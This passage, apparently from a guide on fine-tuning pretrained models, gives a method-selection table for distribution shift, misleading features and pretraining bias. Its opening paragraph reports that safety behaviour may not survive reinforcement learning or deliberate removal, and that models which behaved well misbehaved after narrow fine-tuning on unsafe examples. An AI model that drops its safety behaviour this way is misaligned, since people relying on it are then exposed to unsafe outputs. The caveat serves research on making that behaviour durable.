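All these measurements are losses on held-out text after supervised fine-tuning. They do not show that a safety behaviour would survive reinforcement learning or a deliberate attempt to remove it. Tice and colleagues' well-behaved models, whose pretraining data also included the relevant material, still misbehaved after narrow fine-tuning on unsafe examples.

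### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what will change after training. A developer will not be able to identify the best option from ordinary validation accuracy, so they should test on held-out examples of the expected shift.

| Situation | What to try first |
|---|---|
| New data will closely resemble the fine-tuning data | Full fine-tuning, with the output layer trained first |
| New styles, places or viewpoints, and good pretrained features | Train the output layer first, then fine-tune; if the model has a zero-shot classifier, average the weights with α = 0.5 |
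| Poor pretrained features | Full fine-tuning, or a different pretrained model |
| A misleading feature in the downstream data | A small, carefully edited dataset, or a last layer retrained on balanced groups; a larger pretrained model is unlikely to be enough |
| A known bias from pretraining | Add the feature to downstream examples at random and fine-tune every layer |
| Others will fine-tune the model later | Mix some of the important data into pretraining, and some general text into the stage that follows |
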